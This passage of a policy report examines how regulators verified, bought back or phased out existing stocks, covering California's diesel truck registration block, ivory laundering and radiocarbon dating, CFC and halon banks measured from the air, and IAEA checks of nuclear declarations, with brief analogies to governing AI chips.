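Owners may misjudge how long a car would have lasted, particularly once it is gone. Sandler (2012), in *Clunkers or Junkers?*, avoided this problem by using California's emissions inspection records from 1998 to 2010. He estimated how much the scrapped cars would have polluted by following similar cars whose owners had not sold them to the Bay Area program. He found that adverse selection persisted throughout and that the program became steadily less cost-effective as the vehicle fleet depreciated. Inspection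 records track what happened to the comparison cars, but they don't include everything an owner knew about a car's condition.

### California's diesel truck rule

In December 2008, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution agency, adopted the Truck and Bus Regulation, which applies to diesel vehicles over 14,000 pounds that are already on the road. The regulation set deadlines based on the age of the engine.

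Owners of many heavier trucks had to comply twice. According to CARB's *Enforcement Data*, for example, a truck over 26,000 pounds with a 2002 engine needed a particulate filter to trap exhaust soot from 2013, and a 2010 or newer engine by 2021. The two deadlines were eight years apart for all engines made between 1996 and 2006. The oldest heavy trucks and most lighter ones had no filter requirement, but their owners had to replace them by deadlines that began in 2015. Since January 2023, nearly all covered vehicles have needed a 2010 or newer engine.

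CARB at first relied on audits to find violators. Compliance among heavy trucks fell from 85% to between 70% and 75% in the two years to 2015, partly because more trucks came under the rule each year, according to Transport Topics' *CARB Truck and Bus Regulation Compliance Declined in 2015*. Bruce Tuter, a CARB manager, recalled truckers telling him they would act when they were caught.

The agency then began searching vehicle registration data for trucks that were too old. As FreightWaves' *California emissions law brings "catch me if you can" era to a close* explains, an owner who did not answer a violation notice within 30 days could no longer renew the truck's registration. A 2017 state law made this check automatic from January 2020. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now refuses to register a truck unless it complies or is exempt. For heavy trucks, the automatic check started with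 models from 2000 or earlier and reached 2008–2010 models in 2023.

| Year | Estimated compliance | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 70–75% (heavy trucks) | Mainly audits |
| 2016 | 66% | Mainly audits |
| 2019 | 86% | Data searches and individual registration holds |
| 2020 | 98% | Automatic registration block for the oldest trucks |

The 2016 and 2020 figures come from CARB's *2020 Annual Enforcement Report* (2021), and the 2019 figure from FreightWaves' *How California uses tech, partnerships to nail trucking emissions violators* (2020). Most of the improvement came before the automatic registration block. But CARB was already withholding registrations one truck at a time, and owners knew the block was coming, so the early improvement is not evidence that withholding registration had little effect.

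A more serious problem with the 98% figure is that CARB calculates compliance from registered vehicles, so a truck that loses its registration can disappear from the calculation. Suppose 86 of 100 trucks comply and the state removes 12 of the other 14 from the register. Compliance rises to 86 out of 88, or 98%, even though nobody has upgraded a truck. The real result was probably between zero and 12 upgrades. Owners could instead have scrapped their trucks, sold them in another state or kept driving them illegally. CARB could narrow the range by looking up the identification numbers of blocked trucks in later registration records, including those of neighboring states.

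### Exemptions and small fleets

CARB also counts trucks as compliant if their owners reported them to its online system to claim an exemption or a more flexible schedule, even if the trucks have no filter or new engine. The share of trucks with the required equipment was therefore lower than the published compliance rate.

The law that created the block also prevents CARB from using a future regulation to make owners retire or retrofit a truck until it is 13 years old, according to CARB's *SB 1 Report*. A truck with fewer than 800,000 miles can keep this protection for up to 18 years. This is grandfathering with an age limit, much like the 30-year limit that Congress could have set for power stations. It reassures someone who buys a truck today, but it also delays any stricter rule for the trucks it protects.

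Small businesses owned most of the noncompliant trucks, according to Joe Rajkovacz of the Western States Trucking Association. They had fewer trucks over which to spread the work of compliance, and an owner who installed a filter could still have to buy a newer engine or truck by the second deadline. One owner told KERO, in *New state air quality regulations put some big rigs permanently off California's roads*, that his father had scrapped all his trucks in 2013 because he was unprepared. The owner added that many owners were immigrants who struggled with the paperwork. CARB offered financial help and gave advice in English, Spanish and Punjabi.

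Rajkovacz's association had sued to stop the diesel rule and lost, but it supported the registration block because members who had paid to upgrade did not want to compete with truckers who had not. A mandate can gain supporters as more owners comply, as long as the government does not later excuse those who waited.

### Payments and yearly registration

A payment program can reduce adverse selection by limiting which owners may sell. USGen made its first offer to owners of cars that had failed emissions tests, but only about 6% of them sold. The cars they sold emitted about 60% more hydrocarbons than the other cars USGen bought, which lowered the cost of removing a ton of hydrocarbons from about $6,000 to a little over $4,000.

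A retrofit mandate reaches owners who would refuse any payment the government could afford, but only if officials can find them. Yearly vehicle registration solves much of that problem because owners have to come to the state, which can check their vehicles each time. License renewals helped New Zealand's gun registry in the same way. AI chips need no yearly permit, so a similar mandate would have to depend on something else that owners regularly need. However, a firmware update could cost chip owners far less than a new engine costs vehicle owners.

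Scrappage payments and mandates can also work together. Resources for the Future suggested letting owners whose cars fail inspection choose between repairing them and selling them for scrap. The inspection would identify the dirtiest cars, and the payment would help owners who could not afford the repair.

Registration also lets officials check whether a retrofit still works. Under CARB's *California's Clean Truck Check* (2023), most heavy vehicles must pass an emissions test twice a year to stay registered. This requirement applies to test deadlines from January 2025 onward.

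The diesel rule applies to trucks registered in other states whenever they drive in California, but the DMV block does not affect them, so CARB has to find them by other means, such as roadside inspections. Its compliance estimates range from 71% to 100% depending on fleet size and where the trucks are registered, so the 98% figure for California-registered trucks does not apply to all trucks on the state's roads.

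## Radiocarbon dating and market surveys of ivory sold as old stock

A carved ivory bangle has no visible date, unlike a truck, whose identification number shows roughly when a factory built it. When governments banned sales of new ivory but exempted old ivory, sellers could launder new ivory by passing it off as old, just as sellers of banned refrigerants have labeled new gas as recycled. In 2018, laboratory tests showed that three quarters of 109 supposedly legal ivory pieces from European sellers were too young to count as antiques. Registration did little to prevent laundering in Hong Kong and mainland China, because sellers could reuse the same registered weight or certificate.

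### Exemptions for old ivory

In 1989 the member countries of CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, voted to ban international trade in African elephant ivory. CITES covers trade between countries, so sales within a country remained legal unless its own government prohibited them (Espin 2023, *Ivory Act 2018 c.30*). Hunters could also bring trophies home as personal effects.

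Governments that restricted domestic ivory sales usually exempted older ivory, such as the keys of an 1890 piano, because banning its sale would not save the elephant it came from. At the time of the 2018 tests, sellers in the European Union could offer worked ivory from before 1947 as antique without a certificate. They needed one for ivory acquired between 1947 and 1990, according to Firstpost's *Traders are still selling illegal ivory openly across Europe, says study*.

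Earth League International's *Blending Ivory* (2015), based on undercover investigations in Hong Kong and mainland China, reported that legitimate businesses laundered illegal ivory by importing it as pre-ban stock, antiques or hunting trophies.

### Dating ivory by the carbon from nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons tests accidentally gave scientists a way to date recent ivory:

1. Above-ground tests, mostly in the early 1960s, nearly doubled the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the air. The level has fallen steadily since.
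2. Plants absorb carbon from the air and elephants eat the plants, so new ivory has about the same level of carbon-14 as the air had a year or two earlier.
3. A laboratory drills out a little powder, measures its carbon-14 and looks up when that level occurred.
4. Most levels occurred twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. A second sample can settle which date is right, because a tusk's inner layers are newer than its outer ones.

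Cerling, Barnette and colleagues (2016), in *Radiocarbon dating of seized ivory confirms rapid decline in African elephant populations*, measured elephant hairs of known age to work out the relationship for recent years:

F = 11.09197 − 0.0049928 × year

where F is the carbon-14 level relative to a fixed standard. A level of 1.05 therefore means that the ivory grew in about 2011, give or take a year and a half.

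The radiocarbon date also depends on where the laboratory drills. Ivory at the base of a tusk's hollow root formed just before the elephant died, so it dates the death. A carver may have cut that part away, and ivory from any other part of the tusk could have formed decades earlier.

Radiocarbon dating cannot identify the newest ivory. Pachnerova Brabcova, Kufnerova and colleagues (2024), in *Radiocarbon and ivory live together in perfect harmony*, report that it generally works for ivory formed between 1956 and 2017. Carbon-14 levels have now fallen so far that ivory formed after 2017 looks the same as ivory from before 1947. Ivory from 1947 to 1955 also looks the same as older ivory. Moving the legal cutoff for antiques to the mid-1950s would remove this second problem, but a tusk from an elephant killed this year could still pass as Victorian.

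### Tests of seized shipments and antique shops

Cerling and colleagues dated 231 tusks from 14 large shipments seized between 2002 and 2014. About 90% came from elephants that had died less than three years before the seizure. Only one tusk was more than six years old, and it was about 19. If smugglers had been drawing on stockpiles from before the ban, many tusks would have been decades old.

The 231 tusks came from only 14 shipments, and tusks from one shipment tend to be alike, so they provide less evidence than 231 independent samples would. Shipments that officials missed could also have differed from the ones they caught. The study dated raw tusks in transit, so it does not show what shops were selling as old.

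The 2018 tests looked at shop goods directly. The campaign group Avaaz paid for 109 pieces from ten European countries, all advertised as antiques from before 1947 or with no stated age, and a laboratory at Oxford University dated them. Earth League International's *Illegal Ivory Trade in Europe* (2018) gives the results as percentages, which correspond to roughly these numbers of pieces:

| When the ivory grew | Pieces | Legal position in the EU |
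|---|---|---|
| Not shown to be later than 1947 | 28 (26%) | Legal as an antique |
| From 1947 until the 1989 ban | 60 (55%) | Legal only with a certificate |
| After the ban | 21 (19%) | Illegal |

Avaaz said that none of the pieces came with a certificate, so it counted both younger groups as illegal. The owner of a carving from the 1960s might have obtained a certificate by applying, but no paperwork could have made the 21 newest pieces legal. Some of the middle group may also have come from elephants killed after 1989, since the tests show only when the ivory grew. The share of these pieces that came from elephants killed after 1989 is therefore at least 19%.

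Earth League International deliberately chose a varied set of sellers, countries and prices instead of a random sample, so the share of pieces found to be illegal is not an estimate for the European market. According to McGrath (2018), all the pieces from Bulgaria, Italy and Spain were illegal, compared with a fifth of those from the UK.

British dealers had cited more favorable evidence from a 2016 survey, in which researchers recorded 1,700 ivory items for sale online and classed every one as a worked antique, according to Antiques Trade Gazette's *Ivory survey vindicates UK antiques industry*. The researchers did not date any of the pieces, and expert judgments of age can be wrong. Charles University's *A deep look into elephant teeth and the practices of antique traders* reports a Czech study in which an expert judged 14 of 25 seized items to be antique, but radiocarbon dating showed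 that 12 of those 14 were not. An expert would probably do better with ordinary shop goods, since the seized items came from an operation against illegal online sales, but a survey that relies on appearance is still weak evidence that ivory is old.

### Registration in Hong Kong, China, Japan and the UK

Four governments registered ivory in quite different ways, and each method left its own opening for new ivory.

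| Place | What officials registered | How new ivory could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | The weight of each trader's stock | A trader replaces sold pieces with smuggled ones |
| China, 2004–17 | Each finished piece, on a separate card | A shop keeps the card and uses it for a similar piece |
| Japan | Old tusks, as owners bring them forward | An owner gives a false account of a tusk's age |
| UK, since 2022 | Each exempt item that an owner wants to sell | An owner falsely declares that an item qualifies |

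A Hong Kong trader quoted in Henderson (2015) told an undercover investigator that officials had recorded only the weight of his raw and finished ivory, so he could replace a piece he sold with one made from illegal ivory. The official totals fit his account. The conservation group WildAid calculated from long-term sales trends that Hong Kong's stock should have run out around 2004. About a decade later, 111.3 tonnes remained and the figure was barely changing, although demand was higher than ever. WildAid may have overestimated legal sales, but illegal restocking is a more natural explanation.

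Laundering also makes coverage look higher than it is. Suppose traders hold 100 tonnes of old ivory and register 60 of them, along with 20 tonnes of new ivory that the law was meant to keep out. Coverage will appear to be 80% when it is really 60%.

China kept more detailed records. From 2004 it required a certificate with each finished piece, and by March 2013 it had approved 182 factories and shops, according to *Ivory Demand in China* (2014). The certificate listed the piece's weight, size and type and carried a photograph, according to TRAFFIC's *A ban on commercial ivory trade in China*. But many bangles, chopsticks and name seals look alike, so a shop that kept the certificate after a sale could reuse it for a new piece with the same measurements. Most buyers had no use for the certificate. IFAW's *Making a Killing* reports that some retailers also sold certificates to unlicensed traders.

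In 2016, researchers from TRAFFIC and WWF, two conservation groups, collected data from 46 licensed shops. Thirteen did not display the cards or suggested that they need not hand them over. China Daily (2017) reported that more than 28% of shops were suspected of laundering, which appears to refer to the same 13. Keeping a card makes laundering possible but does not prove it, so the number of shops that laundered ivory could be higher or lower than 13.

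The illegal market was large. The Art Newspaper (2018) cites an estimate that 75% of China's ivory sales by weight between 2009 and 2014 were illegal. By the same estimate, smugglers brought about 200 tonnes a year into mainland China and Hong Kong, while carvers used 10 tonnes of it a year. Speculators would then have accumulated more than 1,000 tonnes in six years. All of it predates China's 2017 ban and is "old" in that sense.

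Japan's register remained open to old tusks long after the international ban. Private owners hold a large but unknown quantity and were newly registering about 10 tonnes a year for legal sale, according to *Ivory Towers*, an assessment of the Japanese market. An open register helps honest heirs who find an old tusk. But because nobody knows how many old tusks exist, officials cannot tell from the total whether newer ones have been registered as old, so they have to rely on proof of age for each tusk.

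The UK has the narrowest exemptions of the four. Its Ivory Act, which took full effect in June 2022, bans nearly all dealing in ivory but does not restrict ownership. An owner can register certain items for £20, including instruments from before 1975 with less than 20% ivory and other objects from before March 1947 with less than 10%. The owner declares that the item qualifies, receives a unique number at once and can then sell it. Outstandingly important objects from before 1918 instead need a £250 certificate, and a museum expert assesses each one.

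By the end of April 2025, owners had submitted more than 22,000 registrations and more than 300 applications for certificates, according to *Ivory Act 2018* (Defra, 2025), a review by the UK environment department. Certificates have stricter requirements, and APHA, the agency that runs the scheme, had granted 91 of the first 120 applications by March 2023 (APHA, 2023). These figures do not show how much of Britain's old ivory the scheme covers, since people who do not plan to sell have no reason to register.

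Defra considers compliance high, partly because APHA has canceled only about 2% of registrations after screening. APHA screened every registration in the first two years and now screens about a quarter. But the 2% includes only cases that screeners noticed, and a carefully written false declaration could pass. The charity Born Free, rather than APHA, reported one registered item with more ivory than the law allows. APHA could get a better estimate of compliance by inspecting a random sample of registered items and dating those whose owners agree to drilling.

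### The disputed effect of the 2008 sale

CITES has twice let African governments sell ivory from their official stocks. Japan bought the first lot in 1999, and Japan and China bought the second in 2008, with China buying 62 tons. Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe had argued that their elephant populations were healthy and that limited sales would help pay for conservation, according to *Global Trends and Factors Associated with the Illegal Killing of Elephants*.

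In theory, legal ivory could reduce poaching by taking customers from smugglers, but it could also increase poaching by making ivory respectable and illegal pieces easier to hide, as a World Bank article explains. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, concluded that the second effect was stronger. They estimated that illegal ivory production rose by 66% after the 2008 legal sale, according to NBER's *Did a Legal Ivory Sale Increase Smuggling and Poaching?* After considering rival explanations, including changes in the poaching of other species, they still judged that the surge probably began with the sale.

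Their conclusion can be challenged because the sale happened once and affected the whole world market, so there is no separate group of elephants to show what would have happened without it. China was also getting richer, which WildAid credits for the record demand for ivory. If poaching was already rising for that reason, comparing the years before and after 2008 could overstate the sale's effect. The 66% figure is therefore much less certain than the reuse of certificates, which investigators observed directly in shops.

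### Inventories, marks, proof of age and expiry dates

A closed inventory, which accepts no additions after a set date, lets officials check whether the old stock is shrinking as owners sell it. Hong Kong's experience suggests that the inventory has to list individual objects, because if it records only total weight, a trader can replace sold ivory with other ivory of the same weight.

Each object then needs a unique mark that a seller cannot move to another object, like the serial number on a registered American machine gun. AI chips already have serial numbers and could also carry a cryptographic identity, so they should be easier to mark than ivory bangles.

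Inventory marks did not prevent theft from Burundi's government ivory stockpile, but they helped investigators work out where to look. CITES representatives inventoried the ivory in 1989, and the government was supposed to have kept it in sealed containers ever since. *14-Carbon demonstrates that some illegal ivory is being taken from government stockpiles* (Cerling, Brown and colleagues, 2022) examined a 2019 seizure in Uganda in which many tusks had inventory marks from that stockpile. Nine of the 11 tusks dated were more than 30 years old.

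The same tusks also show why an inventory needs proof of age when it opens. The nine tusks came from elephants that had died between 1985 and 1988, at most four years before the count, although the CITES representatives had concluded that most of the 84-ton stockpile was old. Much of the stock they considered old may have been recently poached, and the inventory would have made it look legitimate.

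If all sales become illegal after a set date, nobody needs to prove an item's age after that date. Researchers who visited China's formerly licensed shops in 2018 found that all the shops had stopped selling ivory, according to Save the Elephants' *Game-changing ivory ban takes effect but further efforts needed*. Ivory auctions remained legal and had grown since 2017. The approaching end of legal sales also made stockpiling less attractive. The wholesale price of tusks in China fell from $2,100 per kilogram in early 2014 to $730 in February 2017, according to Dialogue Earth's *China's legal ivory trade is dying as prices fall*. By contrast, exempt American machine guns became more valuable because their owners could go on selling them indefinitely.

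However, ending an exemption can cause a rush to sell. British ivory exports rose from 318 items in 2021 to 749 in 2022, the year the UK ban took effect, then fell to 43 in 2023. Defra suspects traders were selling abroad before the deadline. An expiry date also leaves unsold stock with its owners. It is unclear whether China ever inventoried the ivory its shops and factories still held when they closed, according to EIA's *Mainland China*, and some traders expect the government to allow sales again.

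## Atmospheric measurements and stock estimates of ozone-depleting substances left in equipment

Scientists can estimate how much old refrigerant remains in the world's equipment by measuring the air it leaks into. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, phased out the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar gases. It left the CFCs already inside refrigerators, air conditioners and building insulation largely to national governments. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) reports that these stocks, known as banks, could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. Air measurements also revealed new CFC production that no country had reported.

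### Why the treaty missed existing stock

CFCs carry chlorine into the upper atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol limits each country's production and consumption of CFCs, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Keeping a 1985 refrigerator running therefore doesn't count as consumption, even if the refrigerator leaks. Developed countries stopped making CFCs first, and all countries agreed to end nearly all production of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, by 2010.

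In the 1970s, most CFCs went into spray cans, solvents and other products that released them almost immediately, so a cut in production soon reduced emissions. Manufacturers later used them mainly in products designed to hold the gas. Lickley and colleagues estimate that up to 90% of CFC-11 and CFC-12 production in the 1990s went into banks, the stocks held in equipment and products. Rigid insulation foam loses only about 3.7% of its CFC-11 a year, so about half remains after 19 years.

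The rules for old stock also made laundering possible, as they did for ivory. Trade in recycled CFCs remained legal after limits on new production began, and in the 1990s smugglers labeled newly made CFCs as recycled. Customs officers had to rely heavily on paperwork because well-cleaned recycled gas is chemically the same as new gas.

### How to estimate a bank

The basic calculation works like a bank balance:

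bank at end of year = bank at start + production − emissions − destruction

Suppose the world's equipment holds 1,000,000 tonnes of a gas at the start of a year. Factories make another 50,000 tonnes, of which 10,000 escape during manufacture. Existing equipment leaks 4% of its contents, or 40,000 tonnes, and special plants destroy 5,000 tonnes. The bank at the end of the year is

1,000,000 + 50,000 − (10,000 + 40,000) − 5,000 = 995,000 tonnes

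Researchers can estimate the emissions by listing each type of equipment and its leak rate, or they can work backward from the air. For example, in about 2016 the air contained roughly 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, assumed that the gas lasts 57.5 years on average before sunlight and chemical reactions destroy it. The calculation is then:

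1. Natural destruction should have lowered the level by about 230 ÷ 57.5 = 4 parts per trillion a year.
2. The level actually fell by only 1.
3. Emissions must therefore have added about 3, which corresponds to roughly 67,000 tonnes a year in their full model.

The result depends on how long CFC-11 is assumed to last in the atmosphere. If its lifetime were only 45 years, as scientists once thought, the same measurements would imply emissions more than a third higher. This difference adds up over decades. Lickley and colleagues show that with a 45-year lifetime, no CFC-11 would have been left in equipment by 2010, while with the newer, longer estimates, almost 1 million tonnes would have remained.

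Small errors in reported production matter just as much, because a bank is the difference between two much larger totals, production and emissions. If factories reported making 10 million tonnes and 9 million escaped, the estimated bank would be 1 million tonnes. If they had actually made 5% more, the bank would be 1.5 million tonnes.

Lickley and colleagues combined both methods. They simulated a million possible histories of production and leaks, then gave more weight to those that matched the emissions inferred from the air. They concluded that the banks were larger than recent international assessments had found. A substantial amount of CFC-12 probably remained, for example, although a 2018 assessment had treated that bank as exhausted.

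They also concluded that factories had made about 13% more CFC-11 since 1955 than earlier assessments assumed. The 13% partly reflects their model's starting assumption that production before 1989 was most likely around 15% above the recorded figures, so it is weaker evidence of underreporting than it appears.

### The cost of leaving banks alone

Lickley and colleagues then compared three scenarios. In the table, the ozone hole counts as recovered when ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica return to their 1980 level. CFC emissions between 2000 and 2100 are given as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century.

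| What happens to the banks | Ozone hole recovers | Emissions, 2000–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody collects them | 2080 | 34 billion tonnes |
| Complete destruction in 2020 | 2074 | 25 billion tonnes |
| Complete destruction in 2000 | 2067 | None |

These figures are upper limits on what bank policy could achieve, since no government could find and destroy every old refrigerator and insulated wall. The opportunity also passed quickly. By 2020, almost three quarters of the warming effect in the first scenario had already occurred.

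By 2020, equipment had released 86% of the CFC-12 it would emit this century without intervention, but only 48% of the CFC-11, the other main gas. CFC-12 is mostly in cooling equipment, which a technician can drain, while most of the remaining CFC-11 is in foam. Removing foam from a building still in use can release the gas faster and also removes the building's insulation, so demolition may be the best time to collect it.

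A shrinking stock is therefore a poor measure of success here. An old car stops polluting when it is scrapped, but a CFC bank can shrink through leaks, which are the damage a recovery program would try to prevent.

### Telling new CFC-11 from old leaks

Montzka and colleagues found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. With so little new production, emissions should have fallen as the banks emptied.

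The increase in CFC-11 emissions was too large and sudden to have come from old equipment. The share of the bank that leaked each year would have had to double over 15 years. Demolishing old buildings could release more gas, but this should have started in developed countries, which used most CFC-11 in the 1970s, and US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014.

The difference in CFC-11 levels between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres also grew by 50%, which suggested a source in the Northern Hemisphere. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, two other industrial gases from eastern Asia had risen and fallen together each autumn since 2009. CFC-11 began to follow the same pattern only after 2012.

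Montzka and colleagues calculated that changes in air circulation could account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But when they held emissions constant in their simulations, the gap between the hemispheres did not grow, so circulation alone could not explain the measurements.

The hemispheric gap could also have come from faster leaks in the north, and the argument about leak rates depends on knowing the size of the bank. Later work by Lickley and colleagues helps check that argument because it allowed for larger banks and a wide range of leak rates. Their model could reproduce emissions before 2012 without unreported production, but not the rise after 2012.

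*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) attributes at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Journalists and environmental campaigners had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11. Researchers have not identified where the rest of the increase came from.

China stepped up inspections in 2018 and 2019 but found too little production to account for most of the gas. CFC-11 emissions from eastern China nonetheless fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the 7,200 tonnes emitted annually before the rise, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). Global emissions fell by about a quarter in one year. The timing suggests that publicity and enforcement worked. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and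 colleagues, 2026) also found evidence that China had phased out CFC-12.

The increase had gone on for more than five years before the measurements showing it were published in May 2018. The measurements also detected only the gas that escaped, which could be a small part of what factories made. If 21% escapes during manufacture, as Lickley and colleagues assume, 13,000 tonnes of emissions would correspond to about 61,000 tonnes of production.

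Most of the rest would have gone into foam. Lickley and colleagues estimate that unreported production enlarged the CFC-11 bank by about 140,000 tonnes, and later estimates range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. This illegally produced gas is now part of the existing stock, and the treaty does not prohibit its future leaks.

AI chips leave no such trace in the air, so the closest equivalent would be to compare the number made with the number declared.

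### Halon banking

Halons are fire-extinguishing gases that also destroy ozone. Governments ended halon production but let owners keep the existing stock for uses that had no good substitute, such as putting out fires on aircraft. Under this arrangement, called halon banking, companies recover the gas from retired equipment, clean it and supply it to the remaining users.

The treaty's technical advisory panel, TEAP, tracks halon 1301, the most important of these gases, in its *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026). The table shows the panel's successive estimates of the total bank, the part available to refill equipment, and when that part will run out.

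| Year of estimate | Total (tonnes) | Available (tonnes) | Expected to run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | About 31,700 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

Between 2015 and 2022, the total fell by 18%, but the available part fell by half. When a fire, false alarm or leak empties a system that must stay in service, its owner refills it from the available supply, so the amount in permanent systems stays much the same while that supply shrinks. An official who looked only at the total would badly underestimate the coming shortage.

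Recovery has also brought in less halon than planners hoped. A 2015 estimate suggested that ships sent for scrap could provide 200 to 300 tonnes of halon 1301 a year, but Bangladesh and India reported only 22 tonnes over the latest three years. TEAP found that many cylinders had disappeared before the ships reached the breaking yards. Some shipowners kept the gas for their other vessels, thieves stole cylinders to resell, and some ports required the cylinders to be removed. The 22 tonnes therefore excludes the halon that owners kept.

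Halon's high value encourages owners to save it, but carbon credits can give them a reason to destroy it. In 2025, the treaty's member countries noted with concern that people were deliberately destroying halon 1301 to earn these credits. Destroying unwanted CFCs benefits the ozone layer and the climate, but destroying halon that an airline will need could lead governments to authorize new production. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, has already encouraged countries to consider an exemption that would allow new production for aircraft cargo compartments.

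Air measurements provide an independent check on TEAP's halon estimates. TEAP's model calculates emissions using information about equipment and leak rates, without adjusting these inputs to fit the measurements, and its results have matched the measurements well through 2024. Researchers are also comparing a map of halon emissions in northwestern Europe with the locations of aircraft maintenance sites. Some sites are close to areas of high emissions but others are not, so researchers cannot yet tell from the map which sites are responsible.

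The same kind of check has found a discrepancy for HCFC-141b, a gas that replaced CFC-11 in many foams. Emissions modeled from reported production followed the trend in measured emissions until 2017, then diverged from it through at least 2021. The cause could be unreported production or a fault in the model.

### Bank policy in 2026

Governments are now paying more attention to banks of gas left in equipment. The treaty's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply, is helping 127 countries prepare inventories of used or unwanted gases and plans to collect and dispose of them, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Fund's *Decision 91/66* requires the plans to consider recycling and affordable destruction. The inventories are only a first step, and many countries are preparing them decades after the gas began to leak.

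In November 2026, the treaty's members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, the Ozone Secretariat reports. This money mainly supports the phaseout of newer gases, not the destruction of banks. Members also approved a new destruction method, steam plasma arc, which destroyed more than 99.99% of each of four gases in the test data TEAP reviewed.

They could not agree on stronger measures against illegal trade or on arrangements for new atmospheric monitoring stations, particularly in developing countries. Without more stations, scientists may again detect a global increase but be unable to locate all of it.

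### The results of controlling production first

Controlling production first was the right priority. CFC-11 emissions fell 85%, from about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to 54,000 tonnes a year between 2002 and 2012. Governments could do this by regulating a limited number of chemical producers, without inspecting refrigerators in people's homes. Ending legal production also made cheating easier to notice, because emissions should then have kept falling.

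But governments could have collected more old gas while they were ending production. Waiting from 2000 to 2020 delayed ozone recovery by at most seven years, from 2067 to 2074. The delay they could realistically have avoided was shorter, since much of the gas was in foam. Refrigerators were a better target, and European countries have recovered gas from refrigerator foam since 2002. Collection will become harder with time because, by 2040, most of the remaining HCFC-141b will be in spray foam and building panels, which cost more to remove than refrigerators do to process.

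The treaty's other large exemption may do at least as much harm. It allows factories to make ozone-depleting gases as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. According to Reimann (2026), early evaluations expected feedstock emissions to stay negligible. The usual assumption was that 0.5% of production would escape, but the new projection is 3.6%, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. The higher rate could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar and tropical regions by 6 to 11 years.

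Lickley and colleagues had already used air measurements to estimate that emissions of CFC-113, which factories still use as a feedstock, averaged about 7,300 tonnes a year between 2005 and 2015. Reported production and the assumed 0.5% leak rate would explain only about 700 tonnes a year.

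## Case histories of nuclear material declared, bought back or returned

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 covers material that countries already had when they joined, whereas the Montreal Protocol left old refrigerant largely to national governments. Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and let its inspectors check it. South Africa's 1991 declaration was consistent with 15 years of production records, but laboratory samples contradicted North Korea's 1992 declaration. Governments have also bought nuclear material or taken it back. The largest purchase removed 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium from Russia, probably 38% to 48% of the country's stock.

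Most purchases and returns involve highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, fuel for power stations is usually 3% to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%.

### The initial report

A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must send the IAEA an initial report listing its nuclear material as of the last day of the month in which the agreement took effect. The report is due within 30 days of that date. South Africa's agreement took effect on September 16, 1991, so its report listed the material it held on September 30. North Korea's agreement took effect on April 10, 1992, and the country submitted its report on May 4, according to the IAEA.

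A declaration is correct if the listed material matches its description, and complete if the list leaves nothing out. Inspectors check correctness by measuring the material themselves and comparing the results with the country's accounts. Completeness is harder to check because inspectors must look for material that is not on the list.

According to an Acronym Institute document, uranium not yet pure enough for enrichment or fuel-making is exempt from the initial report and subject mainly to reports of imports and exports. South Africa's list therefore left out a plant near Johannesburg that turned slurry from gold mines into impure uranium oxide.

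Countries with little or no nuclear material can also sign a "small quantities protocol." The original version suspends the requirement to file an initial report and the IAEA's right to inspect, which the IAEA considers a significant obstacle to judging compliance. The exemption is somewhat circular, because a country qualifies by having little material but doesn't have to file the report that would list what it has.

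### Reconstructing South Africa's production

South Africa had enriched uranium for years without inspections, so in 1991 the IAEA's member countries asked the agency to verify that its list was complete. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the investigation. The main calculation was a balance of uranium-235 at each enrichment plant. Enrichment splits uranium into a small enriched portion and a large depleted one but does not create or destroy uranium-235, so

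U-235 in feed = U-235 in enriched product + U-235 in depleted uranium + losses

Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 711 kg of uranium-235, and declared 500 kg of HEU enriched to 90%, which contains 450 kg of uranium-235. If nothing was lost, the 99.5 tonnes of depleted uranium should contain the other 261 kg, or 0.26%. If the plant's measurements showed 0.20%, the depleted uranium would contain only 199 kg, and 62 kg would be missing. The IAEA's planning figure for one weapon is 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. An error of 0.06 percentage points in measuring the depleted uranium could therefore make it seem that enough uranium-235 for two weapons was missing, or hide a real loss of that size.

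South Africa's accounts showed apparent discrepancies in the balances of both plants. The older plant, which had made the HEU, had no formal program for checking its measurements of depleted uranium because managers thought the material had little value. They had also been unwilling to interrupt production for a proper stocktaking.

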